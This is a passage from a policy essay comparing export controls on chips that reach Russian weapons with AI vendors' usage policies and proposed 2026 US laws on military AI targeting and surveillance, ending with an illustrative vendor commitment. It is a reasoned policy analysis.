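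Later counts are larger, partly because investigators have taken apart more weapons. In January 2024 the Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts analysed about 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons and found that companies based in the United States had produced 72 percent of them. After a single night's attack in October 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 549 Russian drones and missiles had contained 102,785 foreign-made parts, or about 187 per weapon. His figure must be an estimate based on earlier teardowns, because nobody could have recovered and examined every weapon within a day. It also counts individual parts, whereas the earlier studies counted types of parts.

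These totals don't measure how many chips got past sanctions. Russia bought many of the parts legally before 2022, and a company's name on a chip does not show who sold it to Russia. Some chips may also be counterfeit. Manufacturing dates are better evidence. Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons used in wars, examined a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at Kharkiv in January 2024. The missile contained more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three-quarters of them linked to American companies, and most carried date codes from 2021 to 2023. North Korea cannot have assembled it before March 2023. Recent chips had therefore reached North Korea, one of the most heavily sanctioned countries in the world, gone into a missile and arrived in Ukraine within about ten months.

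### How the chips get there

A chip maker typically sells to a large distributor, which sells to smaller companies. One of these smaller companies, perhaps a trading firm in Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, sells to a Russian importer that supplies an arms factory. Every company except the last two may believe, or claim to believe, that the chips are for civilian electronics.

US prosecutors described such a chain in 2023, when they charged three people over shipments from two small companies in Brooklyn. The companies bought electronics from American manufacturers and distributors and sent them through intermediaries in countries including Turkey and China. Investigators had found the same types of components in Russian drones, missiles and electronic warfare equipment. The shipments were worth millions of dollars, a tiny fraction of sales in the chip industry, which sells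 about a trillion semiconductors a year.

Under the foreign direct product rules, US law covers some of these chips and certain other items made abroad because they were made using American technology or equipment, regardless of how much American content they contain. For Russia and Belarus, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, this can include foreign-made items that will be built into parts produced in those countries. The rules establish jurisdiction, but they do not help a distributor identify which customers will resell to Russia.

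### Customs codes and the no-re-export clause

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan therefore agreed on a list of the goods Russia most needs for its weapons. Since February 2024 it has contained 50 customs codes, sorted into tiers, with four codes for integrated circuits in the top tier. Customs codes are much coarser than the entries on an export control list, so a single code covers the processors in both washing machines and cruise missiles. But nearly every country uses the same codes, so an official in Kazakhstan can spot a sudden rise in trade without knowing what any particular chip does. Banks and distributors can also use the list to decide which orders to question.

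In December 2023, the EU added Article 12g to its main regulation on trade with Russia. Since 20 March 2024, an EU company that sells listed goods outside the EU, except to partner countries such as the United States and Japan, must include a contract term forbidding the buyer to re-export them to Russia or for use there. The listed goods include the shared high-priority goods, aviation goods and firearms. The contract must provide adequate remedies for a breach, and an exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority.

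The European Commission's model clause would also require the first buyer to use its best efforts to stop resellers further down the chain from defeating the ban, and to maintain a way of detecting any that do. Like the "reasonable efforts" duty in Anthropic's 2024 terms for Google's cloud, this duty weakens with each resale. The exporter has a contract with the first buyer, but the company most likely to ship the goods to Russia may be the fourth buyer.

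The clause gives an honest distributor a reason to ask questions and a legal ground for refusing an order. A buyer that resells to Russia also cannot claim that nobody told it not to. But a trading firm set up to evade sanctions will sign it anyway, and can close before a European exporter takes it to court. The EU partly addressed this in June 2024 with a rule that, from December, required exporters of the high-priority goods to assess the risk of diversion themselves.

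### Whether supply fell

The controls seem to have made chips more expensive and slower to obtain without cutting Russia off. The Kyiv study found that Russia's imports of high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 percent below their level before the controls. These figures are in dollars, so if prices rose, the number of parts fell by more.

Economists at the Bank of Finland found in 2025 that Chinese exporters had raised their prices for controlled goods by about 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with about 9 percent for other customers. The higher prices left Russia with less money for other things, and they account for some of the apparent recovery in its imports. Pressure on particular routes also had some effect. In July 2024 a US Commerce official said that shipments of high-priority goods from Hong Kong to Russia had fallen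 28 percent between January and May, though Hong Kong's figures alone cannot show whether traders had moved to other routes.

The effect of the no-re-export clause is hard to isolate because the clause came into force in the same months as American threats to penalise foreign banks that served Russia's arms industry. Meanwhile, Russia greatly increased its production of long-range attack drones, though the controls may have kept it from building even more. An arms factory needs relatively few chips, can afford a high markup and can redesign a circuit around a Chinese substitute, so it can be supplied even if only a modest number of chips get past the controls.

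### Suing the chip makers

In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics in Texas state court over five attacks between 2023 and 2025. They accuse the companies of negligence and wilful ignorance. They say the companies did too little to stop their chips from reaching Russian weapons through resellers, despite years of teardown reports, press coverage and government warnings that this was happening. In September 2024, a US Senate subcommittee had criticised how Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and Analog Devices oversaw their distributors.

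Intel replied that it had stopped all shipments to Russia and Belarus when the war began, that it complies with export law, and that it holds its distributors to the same standards. Chip makers have also argued that they cannot track each chip after a sale and that traders divert their products without their knowledge. This is credible for a part that costs a few dollars and passes through several warehouses. It is less convincing for an unusual order, such as a large purchase by a month-old company, because a distributor can notice the order without tracking any chips.

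The plaintiffs also have to connect a particular company's conduct to a particular explosion, and American courts are cautious about accepting such links. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out Mexico's suit against American gun makers. Mexico argued that the companies knew some dealers sold to traffickers, but the court held that knowing this and failing to police the dealers better did not amount to aiding and abetting their crimes. The Texas plaintiffs are suing for negligence under state law, which has a different test, but the chip makers can make a similar argument.

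### Which kind of part a general model resembles

An F-35 tail section has one use, few buyers and a known aircraft it will go into, so a government licensing it only has to decide whether the customer should have it. The difficulty in the British case was political. Ministers knew enough to refuse but decided that the consequences of refusing would be too serious. A stricter knowledge standard would not have changed the outcome, but a binding rule like the Dutch one would have, because it does not let a government weigh a clear risk against an alliance.

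That rule would be nearly useless for an ordinary chip, because its maker rarely knows the final user. A government that required a licence for every chip would stop ordinary trade long before it stopped missile production. Useful rules focus on where diversion can be detected, mostly at distributors, in customs records and in unusual patterns of orders. Some chips will still get through, so the rules should be judged by how much they reduce diversion and raise its cost.

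A general model resembles an ordinary chip because its vendor designs it for all customers. A special version for the military is closer to the tail section of an F-35. Anthropic knew whom Claude Gov was for and could foresee its use in warfare, so it could not claim ignorance as a chip maker might when its products turn up in a captured drone.

How a vendor supplies a model matters as much as the model's design. A chip works for years after the sale, but a hosted model works only while the vendor or a cloud company keeps running it. That company can look for unusual patterns in a customer's use, as a chip distributor can with orders, and can also cut off a system already in the field. On Claude Gov, Anthropic can neither look for these patterns nor cut off access.

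An open-weight model is harder to control than a chip. Export controls on chips have worked mainly by making each additional part more expensive. To get restricted chips, a Russian arms factory has to find a reseller, pay a markup and wait for a parcel that customs might open. An additional copy of a model like Llama costs almost nothing, and there is no price to raise or shipment to intercept.

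## Usage policies and export rules compared

A vendor enforces its usage policy by refusing service, whereas a government can fine or prosecute someone who breaks an export rule. Both try to keep a product with many ordinary uses out of harmful systems, so they have to settle many of the same points in their rules.

| Element | Usage policies and vendor contracts | Export rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule attaches to | The customer's purpose and the function the model performs | Listed items, then end uses and end users, often only in certain countries |
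| How close the contribution must be | Anthropic (November 2026): software or components for weapons. OpenAI (February 2026): the model itself must not direct the weapon | US: incorporation, or anything that "supports or contributes to" a military item. EU: parts, certain equipment and unfinished products |
| What the supplier must know | Rarely stated; Anthropic may act on suspicion | US: knowledge, including awareness of a high probability. EU: positive awareness, or suspicion in some states |
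| Whether duties pass to intermediaries | Through contracts with integrators | By law, to anyone who re-exports the item, unless an exemption such as the de minimis rule applies |
| Who checks | The vendor or cloud company, if it can see the use | Licensing officers, customs and end-use inspectors |
| What follows a breach | A warning, limits on service or loss of access | Fines, forfeitures or prosecution |
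| Who may grant exceptions | The vendor, often in a private contract | The government, mostly through licences |

### Purpose, contribution and knowledge

Export control starts from lists partly because customs officers have to recognise controlled goods at a border. A list is of little use to a vendor whose customers all use the same few models, so the vendor has to ask what each customer is doing with them. Purposes are hard to observe, so governments often rely on the customer's identity instead, as the United States does with the Chinese navy. OpenAI moved away from restricting customers by identity when it dropped its ban on military uses, and Anthropic does not restrict any industry as such. This lets an army use a model for its paperwork, but the vendor then has to enforce rules about purpose, which is harder than checking identity.

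Neither the US military end-use rule nor Anthropic's weapons clause sets a minimum for how much a component must contribute. Anthropic's clause deals better with information because it names targeting. Under the US rule, it is arguable whether a ranked list of vehicles contributes to a military item. The factors Britain announced in 2002 included how significant a part was to the use that raised concern. A vendor could apply that factor by asking an integrator whether a different answer from the model could change whom or what the system selects.

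Export law is clearer than Anthropic's policy about how much a party's knowledge matters. It protects a seller who had no reason for suspicion at the time of the transfer, whereas a subcontractor could break Anthropic's policy unknowingly. This matters less under the policy, where the penalty is a closed account rather than prison. Still, an integrator needs to know when it has to ask questions, and a policy without a knowledge standard gives it no guidance.

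Export law can also bind a foreign reseller that never signed anything with the manufacturer, whereas a usage policy binds only parties in the chain of contracts.

Exceptions are hard to track in both systems. Governments rarely publish individual licences, but applicants can read the official policy, such as the presumption of denial for exports to the Chinese military. Readers of Anthropic's public help page could not learn from it that the company accepted Claude's use in a Pentagon operation.

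### Where the analogy fails

Export rules mostly restrict sales abroad. They don't determine whether an American vendor should help the American army choose targets, because the Pentagon needs no export licence for software it uses at home. A usage policy can apply to the vendor's own government, but that government also has power over the vendor. An exporter that turns down a foreign army loses a sale, but Anthropic was designated a supply chain risk after it turned down the Pentagon's terms.

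A state's rule covers every company in its jurisdiction, while a usage policy covers only one. As the Internet Governance Project points out, a competitor that accepts the customer's terms can immediately undercut a company that refuses them.

A model's share of a system's value is a poor measure of how important its output is. Suppose an integrator sells the hypothetical targeting system for $5 million and spends $10,000 on the model's answers. Although the model ranked every target, its share is 0.2 percent, far below the 25 percent limit that the United States applies to most destinations.

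The timing also differs. Before a chip leaves the country, a licensing officer has to predict how the buyer will use it for years to come. The vendor of a hosted model can usually start with less information, log how the model is used, and withdraw access if the purpose changes. Later inquiries are therefore more useful for hosted models than for chips.

### Bills to limit the Pentagon's use of AI

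A law could bind a military customer whichever vendor it chose. The broadest of the 2026 proposals is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June. It would require an under secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior to give written approval for "high-consequence" uses. These include AI "in support of lethal targeting decisions, including intelligence fusion or target recommendation".

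That wording covers the middle of the invented pipeline well. The ranked list is a target recommendation, and the summaries and database are part of intelligence fusion, the combining of information from several sources. It is less clear whether the wording covers the loading code, which does the combining, because the AI that wrote it is no longer running. Before approval, the Pentagon would have to test the system realistically, document the system's intended targets and known failures, and arrange logs for use in a later investigation. It would normally notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment.

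The main objection to the bill is that the Pentagon would approve its own uses of AI. One critic, González, told Responsible Statecraft that it was "misleading" to suggest the legislation would prohibit military AI. The approving official could even be Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated against Anthropic. The criticism is fair for targeting support, although Congress could question the official who signed an approval. It is less fair to the rest of the bill. According to *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), the bill would ban most fully autonomous weapons and AI analysis or tracking of US persons inside the country, with narrow exceptions for cybersecurity and protecting troops.

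Contractors that supply the most advanced models would have to report stolen model weights to the Pentagon within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within seven days. Vendors would not learn from these reports how the Pentagon was using their models.

For surveillance, Gillibrand's bill defines a type of record organised around an identifiable person, such as a dossier, watchlist, score or targeting package. The interior ministry's database and ranked list both fit this definition. But the bill applies only to the Defense Department, so a civilian police or immigration agency could build the same system. MeriTalk describes another bill that would extend its limits to intelligence, logistics and operational support that the Pentagon gives to other federal agencies. Military lawyers would then have to review more of this routine support. The same bill would protect staff who report misuse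 of AI, which could matter a great deal, since insiders and leaked files exposed the Unit 8200 archive that Microsoft's first review had not uncovered.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill of 17 March, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), is shorter and in one respect stricter. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, "regardless of the origin of the data used", which would cover the purchased location records that worried Anthropic. It would also forbid using AI "solely" to monitor protests and other constitutionally protected activity. The word "solely" weakens this ban, because an official can usually name another purpose, such as public safety.

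Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive its limit on autonomous weapons for a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that the weapon produces unintended results no more often than trained people doing the same job. This could be a demanding test. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub 2026), cites figures showing that soldiers recognised a tank 84 percent of the time, against about 60 percent for Maven's algorithms in good weather. A weapon that depended on those algorithms would have failed it. The bill has no equivalent test for software that recommends targets to an officer.

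Some of these ideas entered the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require a way for operators to intervene, records of target-selection data and logic, and a repository of failures and near misses. With such records, an investigator could trace a vehicle's high rank to a misread place name.

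Most of the draft's AI text follows a proposal by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* also proposes two tiers of risk, with closer human oversight in the higher tier, and would prohibit warrantless monitoring of people reasonably believed to be in the United States. That limit depends on location, not nationality, so it would protect a foreign student in Ohio but not an American in Paris. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's draft also bans using AI to monitor or profile individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association finds the draft less specific than the rival bills.

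BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon, during its dispute with Anthropic, said its guidelines already prohibit mass surveillance and autonomous decisions to kill. Opponents of the bills could make the same argument. But the executive branch can rewrite a guideline without Congress, and in June President Trump ordered an update of the directive on autonomous weapons. A more practical objection is that the Senate draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposes to cut by two-thirds. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technology.

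NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reports that Slotkin took the inclusion of limits in the Senate's base text as a sign of bipartisan agreement. The House draft did not strengthen human control of autonomous weapons, according to ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for robust limits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December, so the June wording may not become law.

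### Procurement rules and outside audits

Congress has already passed some relevant purchasing rules. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess AI models according to "ultimate use case-based risk". This suits a general model used as a component, because the same model could be assessed more strictly when it ranks targets than when it drafts letters. However, Congress did not define the phrase. The assessment framework is not due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems not until January 2028.

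A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting tool for forty officers might not qualify. Basumallik and colleagues accept that Congress had a reason to leave out detailed standards, which could quickly become outdated. Another section provides for security requirements against theft and tampering. These would apply to companies that host or deploy AI, and therefore to many integrators, but they do not cover what the military does with the system. In a June memorandum, President Trump told officials to revise procurement within 120 days so that they could bring in the newest models quickly.

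Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to use its bargaining power to obtain the data it needs to audit commercial systems. They also recommend unclassified summaries of high-impact systems, with links to purchasing records, and a one-year limit on waivers of safeguards. Records of purchases through resellers currently do not always name the technology's developer, so the public may not learn which vendor's policy applies.

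Vendors can object that audits would expose trade secrets, and Toh and Ayoub accept that some information would reveal intelligence sources. A bigger weakness is that an audit by the buyer does little if the buyer is misusing the model. Vendors can't simply take over the audits either. The Pentagon relied on Scale AI, one of its language model suppliers, to develop a framework for testing such models, and industry leaders want "more mature vendors" to certify their own software.

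They also support a bill to stop government agencies from buying personal information that the constitution or a statute protects, and want limits on passing advertising data to the military for surveillance and targeting. These rules would work whichever model was used to analyze the data, including a downloaded one. However, investigators would lose a quick source of leads, and foreign governments could still buy the same records.

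### Calls to stop supplying AI for targeting

Some groups reject even regulated use. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), issued with other organisations on 16 June, calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the military kill chain. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, which presents a joint report with PAX, gives a reason to do so, arguing that decision-support systems compress the kill chain so much that meaningful human control becomes impossible.

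If that is right, no approval step or audit would be enough. But the claim does not hold for every use, since an officer who plans a strike over several days has time to check the evidence. A complete halt would remove software that could warn the officer about a nearby school. And if a vendor complied with the halt, an army might switch to one that did not. One advantage of a halt is that nobody has to decide how many seconds of human attention are enough.

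The Internet Governance Project would instead strengthen companies' own limits through laws that reward meaningful safety standards and protect companies from retaliation when they resist unreasonable demands. Such a law could prohibit penalties beyond losing the contract, but it should not force a government to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes.

### A sample commitment

A vendor could adopt much of this without waiting for Congress. The following text is an illustration, not any company's policy. Its knowledge standard comes from US export law, part of its contribution test from Britain's 2002 factors, and its record-keeping from the Senate draft.

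1. Functions: No customer may use the model, or code and text that the model has produced, to choose, rank or recommend people or objects for attack, or to prepare orders that a weapon carries out. The same applies to compiling files on people, or recommending people, for covert tracking, detention or a watch list.
2. Contribution: Work is covered if the customer makes or adapts it for a system that performs one of these functions, or if its content could change whom or what such a system selects. The test applies when someone first does the work and again whenever someone reuses it. A seller of a general product is exempt unless it knows of the forbidden use.
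3. Inquiry: A customer breaks these terms if it knows of a forbidden purpose or is aware of a high probability of one. After a red flag, such as a buyer that will not identify the final user, the integrator must ask about the purpose, and the vendor must ask the integrator. If the vendor gets no credible answer within ten working days, it suspends the work in question.
4. Integrators: An integrator must include these terms in its own contracts and use separate access keys for each customer, so that the vendor can suspend one without the others. It must identify the final users to the vendor or to an auditor with security clearance.
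5. Record: Where the vendor has allowed a listed function, the integrator keeps a record for five years. It shows the model version, the sources behind each answer with their dates, and what the human reviewer opened before deciding. The vendor or an independent auditor may inspect it.
6. Exceptions: The vendor may allow a listed function only in writing and for up to one year at a time. It publishes the type of customer, the function, the conditions and its reasons, and may withhold only operational details.

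### The six steps under the commitment

| Step | Strike | Watch list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Loading code | Covered if written for the system; older code is covered once the integrator reuses it | Same |
| 2. Summary of messages | Covered if it could affect the choice of target | Covered if it could affect who is on the list |
| 3. Database entries | Covered | Covered |
| 4. Ranked list | Covered | Covered |
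| 5. Human approval | No model at work, but any record shows what the officer opened | Same, for the official |
| 6. Order or entry | Covered | Covered, because the model writes it for the watch-list system |

The commitment settles several cases that Anthropic's November 2026 policy leaves unclear, including the reused bank code. The integrator would be in breach when it put the old code into a targeting system, but the vendor would see no red flag because the integrator would not need to send it another request.

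An integrator could also buy the loading code from one vendor, the summaries from another and the ranking from a third. Each vendor might see too little to ask questions unless they shared information, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about banned users. Someone who downloads a model has no account that the developer could suspend for breaking the licence.

The commitment would not stop an army with an exception from using the model to rank targets, but it would make the fifth step easier to examine. An auditor could see that an officer had opened the list but none of the reports behind it. In a case like Minab, where an out-of-date database is the best-supported explanation, the record would show how old the entry was. That would help an investigation, but it would protect people only if the software also showed the officer the entry's date before the strike.

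The commitment does not set a minimum time for review, because an officer could meet it by leaving a page open without reading it, and it would delay a commander who already had good evidence. On a closed military network, the vendor would depend entirely on the auditor. A military buyer could also refuse the terms, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling a vendor that insisted on them might face exclusion from defence work.

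### Privacy, secrecy and lost civilian uses

The record needed for an audit is also a privacy risk. Toh and Ayoub describe SKYNET, a US programme that analysed phone metadata in Pakistan. It wrongly identified a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because of regular reporting trips to areas with known terrorist activity, and the government put the journalist on a watch list. A record of the sources could help expose such a mistake, but it would also preserve five years of the journalist's movements and contacts. The integrator could store references to the files instead of copies, but the auditor would then rely on the agency to keep the originals.

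Secrecy makes audits even more expensive, because auditors would need clearances as well as technical skill. Auditors paid by the vendor might hesitate to report a large customer, and a military that paid them would be choosing its own inspector. An enemy would learn from published exceptions that an army uses a certain vendor's model to rank targets, though the press had already reported this about Claude and Maven.

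The main problem for civilian customers would be false alarms. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 business customers, and 20 of them are building forbidden systems. If its checks flag 90 percent of those 20 and 1 percent of everyone else, it will question 18 real offenders and about 1,000 innocent customers. Most could reply in a short email. But a newspaper analysing leaked messages may be unable to explain its work without endangering a source, and a small rescue charity that ranks people in drone footage may have no one to answer the questions.

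Automatic refusals would be quicker but would probably block more legitimate work. The Internet Governance Project reports that a built-in restriction on the word "pathogen" hindered the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A duty to ask lets a customer explain itself before it loses service. But some honest customers would switch to a downloaded model to avoid the questions, and so would some of the 20 that the vendor was looking for.
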